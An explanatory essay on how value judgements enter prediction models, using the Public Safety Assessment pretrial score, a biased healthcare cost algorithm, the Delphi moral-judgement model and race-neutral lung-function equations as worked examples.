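# Value judgements in AI prediction models

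## What a prediction model does and what it would mean for it to carry values

A prediction model is a program that learns from past cases to output a class or a probability for a new case. Hospitals use such models to find patients who are likely to fall ill, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again before trial. The word "prediction" is used more loosely here than in ordinary speech. Pizzochero and Ratti, in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026), give the example of a network that labels a patch of lymph tissue as cancerous. Engineers call this output a prediction even though the cancer is already there.

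People usually use predictions to make decisions, and decisions about patients or defendants rest on value judgements, or judgements about what is good, fair or permissible. A prediction model seems to need no such judgements, since it only estimates how likely something is, but many writers disagree. Whether they are right depends on how the models work and on what it means for a model to "carry values", a phrase with several senses that are easily confused.

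### One score, from past records to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is a score that judges in many American courts see when they set the terms of someone's release before trial. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment*, Arnold Ventures tested hundreds of risk factors on 746,525 past cases from more than 300 jurisdictions and kept the nine that best predicted missed court dates and new arrests.

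The outcome is the event that a model's designers train it to predict. The PSA has three: a missed hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that helps courts adopt the score, defines a new arrest as any arrest during pretrial release, whether by citation or summons or ending in custody. The label is the recorded value of the outcome for each past case, which for a new arrest is yes or no. The inputs are the facts about a person that the model uses to make its prediction. The PSA uses seven to predict a new arrest, including age, pending charges and earlier convictions. Race and geography are not among them, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states.

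Training fits a model's predictions to the labels using a loss function, a formula that sets the penalty for each prediction error. A common loss function squares the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 1 for "arrested" and 0 for "not arrested". If the model gives someone a probability of 0.3, the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49 when an arrest follows and 0.3² = 0.09 when none does. Training adjusts the model until the total penalty over the past cases is small. Suppose that 28 of 100 people with identical inputs were arrested again. If the model gives them all the same probability q, the average penalty is 0.28(1 − q)² + 0.72q², which is smallest when q is 0.28, the share who were arrested. The loss function is therefore used to score predictions and also shapes the model, so changing it changes what the model learns. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence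 Algorithms* (2026) draws attention to this double role.

The PSA presents what its designers learned as a table of points, short enough to add up by hand. For example, police might arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge against him is pending. He has no convictions and has never missed a hearing. The table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives him two points for being 22 or younger and three for the pending charge. Five points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If he were 23, he would have three points and a score of 3.

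To turn a score of 4 into a probability, someone has to look up how people with the same score have behaved. A *Sample Release Matrix* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department, in California, lists a 4 as "68% Likely Arrest Free", which makes the probability of a new arrest 32%. The same sheet uses the scores to assign release levels. The man in our example, who scores 4 for new arrests and 2 on the separate scale for missed hearings, is assigned the lowest level, where he gets reminders of his court date and whatever conditions the statute requires. With a 5 for new arrests, he would also have to check in by phone. A 5 corresponds to a 45% chance of arrest, so for people with the same missed-hearings score, the county's threshold for phone check-ins, the predicted probability at or above which it requires them, is above 32% and no higher than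 45%.

### Four possible results

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) compared PSA scores with what happened in 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. The study left out people who stayed in custody throughout, because nobody can observe whether they would have been arrested or charged again if released. The share of people with no new arrests or charges fell steadily as scores rose, from 92.0% at a score of 1 to 59.6% at 6.

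Suppose a court flags everyone who scores 4 or more. (The PSA sets no such line for new arrests; the threshold is only for illustration.) Scaled down to 1,000 people, the New Mexico figures give four groups:

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (score 4–6)** | 106 true positives | 223 false positives | 329 |
| **Not flagged (score 1–3)** | 89 false negatives | 582 true negatives | 671 |
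| **Total** | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table, and each divides by a different group of people:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group in which the outcome occurs: 195 / 1,000 = 19.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people without the outcome: 223 / 805 = 27.7%.
- The false negative rate is the share missed among people with the outcome: 89 / 195 = 45.6%.
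- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 106 / 329 = 32.2%.

About two thirds of the people this court flagged would not have been arrested, and the court would have failed to flag nearly half of the people who were arrested. The score is still informative, because the flagged group's arrest rate is more than twice the 13.3% rate among everyone else. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor could each quote a true number from this table and leave very different impressions.

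The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which varies from place to place. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research gives a base rate of 29.3% for new arrests in Pierce County, which uses the same score. If the false positive and false negative rates there matched those in the table, about 45% of flagged people would be arrested again, instead of 32%.

Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves and needs no threshold. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability, and likewise for other probabilities. The New Mexico data allow a rough check of the Calaveras sheet. For a score of 2, the sheet implies a 15% chance of a new arrest, and the rate in New Mexico was 12%. For a 4 the figures are 32% and 28%, and for a 6 they are 53% and 40%. Applied to New Mexico, the sheet's probabilities would be close at the bottom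 of the scale and much too high at the top, though the scores rank people in the right order. The points may not be at fault, because the New Mexico cases were all felonies, and places differ in how long people wait for trial and how prosecutors bring charges. A calibrated model also isn't necessarily useful. A model that gave every person in the table a probability of 19.5% would be calibrated but could not distinguish between them.

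### What is likely and what to do about it

Court records can confirm or refute a descriptive claim such as "police rearrest about 30% of such people", but they cannot refute a normative claim such as "a 30% chance is high enough to detain someone". To get from the first claim to the second, a judge needs a further premise, such as "a court may jail an unconvicted person whose chance of a new arrest is above one in four". Accepting that premise means weighing a person's liberty against harm to others. Someone can accept the 30% figure but reject the premise, perhaps because the new arrest might only be a summons for a petty offence.

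The PSA's sponsors separate the score from the decisions based on it. The score "does not recommend release, conditions of release, or detention", according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. A local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers decides which conditions go with which scores. The organisation's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the matrix, as a matter for the law and a hearing before a judge. As Severson and colleagues point out, the same score can therefore lead to different conditions in different places. The guide also describes a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence. The PSA gives this person a low score, but many jurisdictions choose to set stricter conditions anyway, without changing the risk estimate.

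Two details suggest that the score, as well as the matrix, carries values. New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment PSA Information Page* (2023) shows a score of 2 for new arrests as a "success rate" of 85%, though a failure rate of 15% would be equally accurate. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research says it prefers the language of success because it avoids reinforcing the assumption that people will fail. This choice between two statements of the same fact rests on a view of how courts ought to regard defendants. The other detail is the definition of the outcome. The percentage beside every score depends on whether a summons counts as a new arrest. That percentage is a matter of fact only once people have decided on the definition.

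### Senses of "value-laden"

Philosophers of science call a choice value-laden when it involves moral, social or political values, which they call non-epistemic to distinguish them from standards aimed at truth, such as predictive accuracy. *On "Value-Laden" Science* (Ward, 2021) distinguishes four ways a value can be involved in a choice. The value can motivate the choice, justify it, cause it or be affected by it. Ward's later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, groups the first two as reasons and the last two as causal relations.

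The two causal senses are easy to satisfy. A choice affects values whenever it helps or harms something people care about, as when a storm model leads towns to evacuate. A choice is caused partly by values whenever someone's commitments helped shape it, even if the person choosing doesn't know about them. Ward's example is a 2015 policy of the US National Institutes of Health, which grew out of concern over the exclusion of females from biomedical research and still influences scientists who have never thought about the issue. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to prediction models and concludes that the claim that they carry values is trivially true in both causal senses, because machine learning projects begin with a problem somebody wanted solved and end with effects on the world. Saying that the PSA carries values in these senses does not distinguish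 it from a bus timetable.

A person's reason for making a choice can differ from the reasons that justify it. Ward imagines Peter, who gives up meat. Animal welfare and the climate both justify his decision, but he makes it to fit in with his vegetarian friends. Similarly, an engineer might drop an input because it is expensive to collect and defend the omission on grounds of privacy. We would have to study the engineer to discover her motive, but we could judge whether the omission is justified by assessing the privacy argument alone.

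The difference matters when someone claims that values are unavoidable. Suppose two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, and the engineer flips a coin between them. No moral value motivated her pick, but it still affects the people who bear the mistakes. On Ward's account, she has given no justification for it, value-free or otherwise, because choosing at random means giving up on defending the choice. Ward argues that the best-known argument against value-free science also works best as a claim about justification. That argument is based on inductive risk, the harm that can come from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

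In all of these senses, people make the choices. Sterkenburg treats the statement that an algorithm is value-laden as a claim about the values involved in its engineers' design choices, which doesn't imply that the algorithm itself has desires. Large neural networks fit this account somewhat less easily, because they build many of their own inputs. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts a psychiatrist who selects a measurement such as cortical thickness by hand with a network that constructs features no specialist can readily interpret. He argues, against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that scientists still have meaningful control over other important parts of such systems. That seems right for the choices at issue here, since people decide what even an opaque network should predict and what happens to someone with a high score.

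A stronger claim is that values are part of the inference itself. Johnson defends it in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024). She accepts that algorithms are not free of all human influence, since the data record social patterns, and that designers could perhaps make value-free decisions, though commercial pressure often prevents it. But she argues that even a "superhuman engineer", immune to worldly interests, could not build a value-free algorithm if people use it on real data to make decisions about others. Data never single out one conclusion, so every learning method needs assumptions, and in her view defending those assumptions eventually draws on social and political considerations. She is arguing against the value-free ideal, the view that only epistemic values should guide the step from evidence to conclusion. Sterkenburg objects that an engineer can adopt an assumption simply because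 she believes it is true of the problem at hand. But he agrees that building a working system requires further choices that the pursuit of accuracy does not settle.

One can doubt Johnson's conclusion and still grant that particular design choices need a moral or political defence. For a score like the PSA, people have to choose at six points:

1. **Outcome and label:** what to predict, and which record will stand for it.
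2. **Inputs:** which facts about a person the model may use, race and sex included.
3. **Threshold:** how high a probability must be before someone acts on it.
4. **Measure of accuracy:** how heavily each kind of error counts, in training and in testing.
5. **Comparison between groups:** which rates ought to be equal, the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, another American score for predicting reoffending.
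6. **Effect on the world:** how to build and judge a model when acting on its predictions changes the outcome.

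## Choosing the outcome to predict and how it is labelled

A hospital may want to "find patients who need help", but its records don't show who needed help last year. Training a model requires a label for every past case, so someone has to choose a measure that the hospital did record, such as days on a ward, number of diagnoses or money spent, to stand in for need. Such a measure is called a proxy. Data scientists call the step from aim to proxy "problem formulation", and it determines much of what a model will do before anyone has chosen an input.

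A well-documented example is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access that outsiders rarely get to the inputs, the scores and the outcome that the developer had trained the model to predict. They did not name the developer, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the seller was Optum, a UnitedHealth company.

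Places in the programs are scarce, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient fares in the program and how the same patient would have fared outside it, and nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need has no agreed measure, so the developer used total medical spending over the coming year as the label, which insurance claims record to the dollar. Each substitution can change which patients rank highest. A patient with an untreatable illness may need a great deal of care but gain little from a coordinating nurse, and very ill patients may cost almost nothing if they rarely get to a clinic.

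### An accurate forecast of spending

The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance; 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict spending in the next year. The developer had left race out of the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

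The score was about equally well calibrated for both groups as a forecast of spending. Black patients at the median score went on to have costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The groups differed much more in illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Using earlier studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

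Both sets of figures can be true because insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was about $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less spent on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that one cause is poverty, because poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, even when they have insurance. Another is trust, and the researchers cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the preventive care their doctors recommended when the doctor was Black. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending will on average rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. Excluding race from the inputs could not prevent this, because the disparity was in the label.

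To measure the effect on the program, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict, so the second figure measures the gap and isn't a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

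Doctors had the final say for most patients and could in principle have corrected for the label's effect, but they corrected only a little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band.

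### The same patients under other labels

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method, leaving out race, and changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers tested the models on patients whose records they had kept out of training. The table shows how much of each quantity was found among the 3% of these patients each model ranked highest.

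| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar across outcomes, which slightly overstates the similarity. On chronic conditions, the cost model captured about 71% of what the conditions model did, and on cost, the conditions model captured about 73% of what the cost model did. The racial make-up of the top group varied far more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from the cost model to the conditions model.

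Each model also did best at predicting the outcome it was trained on. A developer comparing the models would therefore keep the cost model if the test outcome was spending, but the conditions model if it was illness. Developers can't use accuracy to choose between the labels, because measuring accuracy already requires a label. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used health scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, which could not have exposed the problem.

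When the researchers contacted the developer, its staff repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced the label with an index combining health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

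### Cost as a label since 2019

Some vendors responded by testing their own products. Milliman, an actuarial firm, checked its MARA risk models for racial bias with metrics like those in the study. The models use insurance claims but exclude a patient's earlier costs, because poor care can lead people who are not especially ill to use many services. This remedy changes the models' inputs rather than the outcome they predict.

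One of the largest American applications still uses cost as the outcome. Medicare uses algorithms to predict what each person's care will cost from their age, sex and diagnoses, and adjusts its payments to private health plans accordingly, according to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). Those plans now cover more than half of the people in Medicare. The adjustment is meant to stop plans from losing money when they take on sicker patients. Expected cost is what matters for that purpose, so the objection that it is a poor proxy for illness does not apply.

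A payment formula fitted to past spending can carry forward past shortfalls in care. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes an alternative. Its researchers compared predicted with observed spending for each racial and ethnic group, and used a measure of disparity to propose "fair spending targets". They then built two algorithms to meet the targets, and argue that such changes need not sacrifice overall predictive performance. These targets are openly normative because they represent what Medicare ought to spend on each group, so somebody has to justify them.

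### Rearrest in place of reoffending

Criminal justice uses a similar proxy. A judge deciding whether to release someone wants to know whether that person will commit a crime, but the Public Safety Assessment and similar scores predict a new arrest, because arrests are what courts and police record. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police never hear of many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people.

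The gaps in police records matter more because they are not random. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites research on drug deliveries in Seattle, where concentrated policing in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how fast people drove, and found that the rate of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for actual speeding. Models that forecast where crime will happen have the same problem because they learn from the crimes that police recorded.

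Scores used in courts are harder to check than scores used in hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the health score against blood tests and diagnoses, but no court has a reliable record of who actually offended, so nobody can make the equivalent of their comparison between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions.

Whether rearrest is a proxy depends on what the user of the model needs to predict. An official who needs to know how many people the police will bring to the county jail next year wants a forecast of arrests, so rearrest is the right label for her.

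### How an extra input can make a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the argument for including every available input can fail when the label is a biased proxy. Many scholars advise modellers to include them all, reasoning that an informative input should improve the predictions and that the model should learn in training to ignore an uninformative one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two districts are of equal size and that half the residents of each are frequent offenders and half are occasional ones. In the heavily policed district, a frequent offender has a 90% chance of arrest in any year and an occasional offender has a 50% chance. In the lightly policed district, the chances are 40% and 10%. Suppose also that two people, one from each district, were arrested last year.

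| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being a frequent offender | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64% | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% |
| Probability of arrest this year | 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 76% | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34% |

The person from the heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to be a frequent offender. It takes fewer crimes to get an arrest record where there are more police, so the same record is weaker evidence of offending. A model that uses only the earlier arrest gives both people a 65% chance of another. Adding the district improves the model's predictions of arrest, but it also gives the higher score to the person who is less likely to be a frequent offender.

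The general result compares two models that predict the proxy. Call the true outcome Y, the proxy Y′, the existing inputs X and the possible extra input Z. Suppose that among people with the same X, Z rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the other way round:

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

If the larger model's prediction is also linear in Z, then leaving Z out makes the average squared error for Y no larger. The example meets both conditions, because living in the heavily policed district goes with more arrests and less offending among people with the same record, and any prediction is linear in an input with only two values. The authors also prove a result that supports the usual advice. Extra inputs do no harm on average if the proxy differs from the truth only by noise unrelated to the inputs, so the harm comes from systematic error in the proxy.

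In practice, a modeller can calculate how Z relates to arrests but not how it relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this problem using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody had recorded true offending, the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions about how the area affects behaviour. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random future offender above a random non-offender. The smaller model did better if people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record, while the larger one did better if they offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not tell from arrest data alone which assumption was right.

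This gives courts a reason unrelated to fairness to leave geography out of a score, as the designers of the Public Safety Assessment did. But someone who believes that neighbourhood strongly affects offending could reasonably want geography included.

For health, the researchers could check against a better measure. They used a synthetic version of the data from the study of the care-management score and trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs. The other had 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts, including race. For each model, they counted how many of the patients it would enrol had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every program size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Dropping inputs reduced the damage but did not remove its source, because both models still predicted cost, which was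 the wrong label for the purpose.

### Labels that record a judgement

Some outcomes, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, exist only because people make judgements. Developers who want a model to predict these outcomes pay people to label examples, as they do for the reward models that score chatbots' answers. The wording of the question the labellers answer helps determine what their labels mean.

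Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested how much the wording matters. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. The rule about dogs, for instance, excluded any that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each version of the task. In total they recruited 3,373 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

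In the descriptive version, participants did not see the code. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. In the normative version, participants read the code, said whether the item violated it and then marked the features that justified their answer. An item violated the code if it had at least one of the features, so the two versions should have produced the same labels.

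More items were labelled as violations when people described features than when people judged violations directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals on which labellers often disagreed about the features, that share rose to 63%. People who judged violations also saw 11 of the 12 features less often than people who described features.

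The gap might have arisen because people who had read the code knew more about the setting. The researchers therefore ran a version in which participants described features after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap remained, as it did when they asked about compliance instead of violation. The order of the questions made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, whereas a mistaken description would have no further consequence. If so, the participants were already weighing false alarms against missed violations, and that weighing became part of the label. The suggestion fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

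Models trained on descriptions were also less accurate and wrongly flagged more items when the researchers tested them against people's direct judgements. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2%, while switching to the normative labels improved it by about 5.5%.

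These figures have two limitations. The researchers picked items in which a prohibited feature was at least arguably present, so ordinary photographs and comments would probably show smaller gaps. They also scored every model against the normative labels, which favours models trained on labels of that kind. That is the right test if the aim is to reproduce the decisions people would make, but a school that wanted its dress code enforced to the letter might prefer the stricter labels. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to judge first and give reasons afterwards.

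### Delphi and the description of morality

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, predicts moral judgements. A user types in a situation, and the model outputs a verdict, such as good for "helping a friend" and bad for "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowd workers, about situations that came largely from online forums and an advice column (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). On new examples, it gave the answer the researchers counted as correct 92.8% of the time. On the stricter task of sorting actions into good, bad and discretionary, it matched the label 80.4% of the time.

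The researchers present Delphi as descriptive ethics, which describes what people believe about right and wrong without endorsing it. By that standard, many of Delphi's failures were factual errors about what people believe. It output "okay" for committing genocide "if it creates jobs", which is surely not what most crowd workers would have answered. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got the website to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and within days it carried a disclaimer.

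Talat, Blix and colleagues object in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that even an accurate Delphi would not be descriptive. A moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, so in their view a system that outputs them is normative whatever its makers intend. They restate the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) and add that a descriptive model does not need a "moral textbook", the Delphi team's phrase for its training data.

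Talat and colleagues also object to taking a majority or an average as the answer. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to its measured weight. They argue that morality has no such measurement to converge on, and that majorities have often been wrong, citing slavery in the past and hostility towards Roma people in Europe today. Societies change their moral views through argument, and nobody can argue with a model's output. It is also unclear who is answerable for that output, since the crowd workers who supplied the judgements have no control over the verdicts the model derives from them.

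In a revised version of their paper, the Delphi researchers, Jiang and colleagues, reply by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers in each country. Nobody supposes that the survey's staff endorse those answers, and the researchers say the same is true of Delphi. Concluding that everyone should follow the majority would take a further argument, which they do not make, and they say that people should not use Delphi for moral advice. They also reject the charge that conflicting judgements make the data unfit for moral theory, because philosophers commonly start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together. They grant that Delphi does not make such revisions.

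What a group of people would say about a situation is a fact, and a model can predict it without anyone endorsing their opinion, just as a survey can report it. But a survey also states who was asked and how their answers divided. Delphi's output was "it's rude", with no mention of who thinks so or how many disagree. An output such as "about 80% of American crowd workers would call this rude" would be much easier to defend as description.

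The choice of labels is harder to reconcile with pure description. The researchers added social media posts, with offensive ones labelled "bad", and they describe this as an attempt to enforce notions of social justice. Later they had annotators correct the model's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. When they tested the new version, Delphi+, against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, its error rate was 0.68%, down from 1.30%. These were sensible responses to ugly outputs, but they moved the model away from reporting opinion, as a survey organisation would if it adjusted its sample until the results agreed with a declaration of rights.

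The researchers have since conceded part of this. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the system as predicting the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and report that the crowd workers were mostly educated and white. They accept that some value-laden choices were inevitable, but still argue that learning from many people's judgements leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing down principles would.

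### Whether a wrong proxy is just a technical mistake

An engineer could accept all of these findings and still deny that they involve values. On this view, the developer of the health score wanted to measure need, chose a poor measure of it and later found a better one. The work of Obermeyer and colleagues gives this view some support, since they call label bias fixable and removed most of the gap by changing only the label.

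The engineer is right that once people have settled on an aim, whether a proxy serves it is a question of fact. The health score's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs. Cost was a poor label for that purpose, and one can show this with blood tests, without any moral premise.

The same label can suit a different aim. Medicare, for example, wants to know what patients will cost. Hospitals run care-management programs partly to save money, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's original choice reasonable. A hospital that wants to cut its total spending has grounds to predict total cost, while one that wants to prevent emergencies should predict avoidable cost, and one that wants to reach the sickest patients should predict illness. Patients' records can't be used to decide which of these aims a hospital ought to have. In the experiment on labels, the Black share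 of the top group was 14% when the label was total cost, 21% when it was avoidable cost, and 27% when it was illness.

Facts can still count against an aim. The researchers note that care-management programs do not reduce costs overall, and mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital. This gives a manager a reason to stop ranking patients by total cost, but that reason depends on what she wants. She might decide to focus on preventing crises, or she might close the program.

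Some clients specify the outcome so precisely that the engineer adds no values of their own, but "health need" is not that precise. The researchers' count of chronic conditions gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It also depends on diagnoses, so a person who seldom sees a doctor may look healthier than she is. Measuring severity or years of life at stake instead would move different patients to the top, and each choice has to be justified by the program's purpose. The repaired label raises the same issue because it mixes health with cost. An engineer can measure how closely any such index tracks illness and spending, but someone has to decide how much accuracy on one to give up for the other.

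## Race and sex as inputs, and what discrimination law requires

Once designers have chosen an outcome, they decide which facts about a person the model may use to predict it. Race and sex are the most disputed inputs. Testing can show whether including either one makes the predictions fit past cases better, but not whether a hospital or court may, morally or legally, treat two otherwise identical people differently because of it. Lung tests are a good example, because they openly adjusted for race for decades and many American hospitals have recently stopped doing so.

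### How a lung test defines "normal"

In spirometry, a patient blows as hard as possible into a tube, and a machine records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (forced vital capacity, or FVC). These volumes are hard to interpret alone, because tall people usually have bigger lungs than short ones. Doctors therefore compare them with a prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published the standard equations for this prediction, which also took race into account. The GLI fitted them to tests of 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no tobacco use and no respiratory symptoms (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*).

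The comparison gives a z score, which is how many standard deviations the patient's result lies from the predicted one. A score below −1.645 counts as abnormal, below −2.5 as moderately impaired and below −4 as severely impaired. About 5% of healthy people score below −1.645, so the first cut-off is a convention about how many healthy people's results doctors are willing to call abnormal.

In the GLI data, Black participants blew less air than White participants of the same age, sex and height, so the 2012 equations predict lower values for Black patients. According to *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, American spirometers lower the expected value by 10% to 15% for anyone labelled Black, which makes the same breath look healthier.

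In an example with invented numbers, the race-specific equations predict 3.6 litres for a White man and 3.1 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. A race-neutral equation predicts 3.35 litres for both. The standard deviation is 0.5 litres in every case.

| Patient's breath | White man, race-specific | Black man, race-specific | Either man, race-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 litres | −2.2 (mildly impaired) | −1.2 (normal) | −1.7 (mildly impaired) |
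| 2.6 litres | −2.0 (mildly impaired) | −1.0 (normal) | −1.5 (normal) |

Switching to the race-neutral equation adds a diagnosis for the Black man at 2.5 litres and removes one for the White man at 2.6 litres.

The GLI's race-neutral equations, called GLI Global, date from 2022. They use data from the same 74,187 people but leave out race. The designers gave extra weight to people from groups with few participants so that the largest groups would not dominate the average. A different weighting would have produced different "neutral" values.

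Researchers disagree about why healthy Black volunteers blew less air. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which describes work at the Veterans Health Administration, considers childhood pollution and poor nutrition more plausible causes than innate differences. If so, a race-specific equation treats damaged lungs as normal, because it compares a man whose lungs were harmed by bad air with other people who breathed the same air. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, suggests that build matters too. He writes that people whose ancestors lived nearer the equator have longer limbs relative to their torsos, which affects lung function. If he is right, comparing patients with their own group would avoid calling healthy lungs diseased. Both causes may be at work, and the GLI data cannot separate them because they record only how much air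 people blew.

### Whom the change reclassified

Moffett and colleagues applied both sets of equations to the tests of 8,431 Black and White patients at one academic medical centre. With the race-neutral equations, severity rose for 22.8% of the Black patients and fell for 19.3% of the White patients. The share with restriction, a condition in which the lungs hold too little air, rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among White patients. Diagnoses of obstruction, or blocked airflow, hardly changed, because doctors diagnose it from the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, and the race adjustment lowers both by similar proportions.

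In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) reanalysed tests of 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 89% of whom were Black. The change in equations raised the share with an abnormal FEV1 from 37.4% to 52.1% among Black patients, and lowered it from 48.0% to 38.0% among White patients and from 29.0% to 20.7% among Hispanic patients.

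The share of the hospital's Black patients with abnormal total lung capacity, which requires a separate test, rose from 6.7% to 40.8%, but this rise can't be attributed to race-neutral equations alone. Only the spirometry results isolate the effect of that switch. For total lung capacity, the hospital had been using older equations with a 12% correction for Black patients. The equations for men dated from 1964 and were based on supposedly healthy volunteers, many of whom smoked. The replacement equations are based on White people only, so they are not race-neutral in the way that GLI Global is. The same mixture of changes contributed to the new overall interpretations that 44.3% of Black patients received.

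### Who gains and who loses

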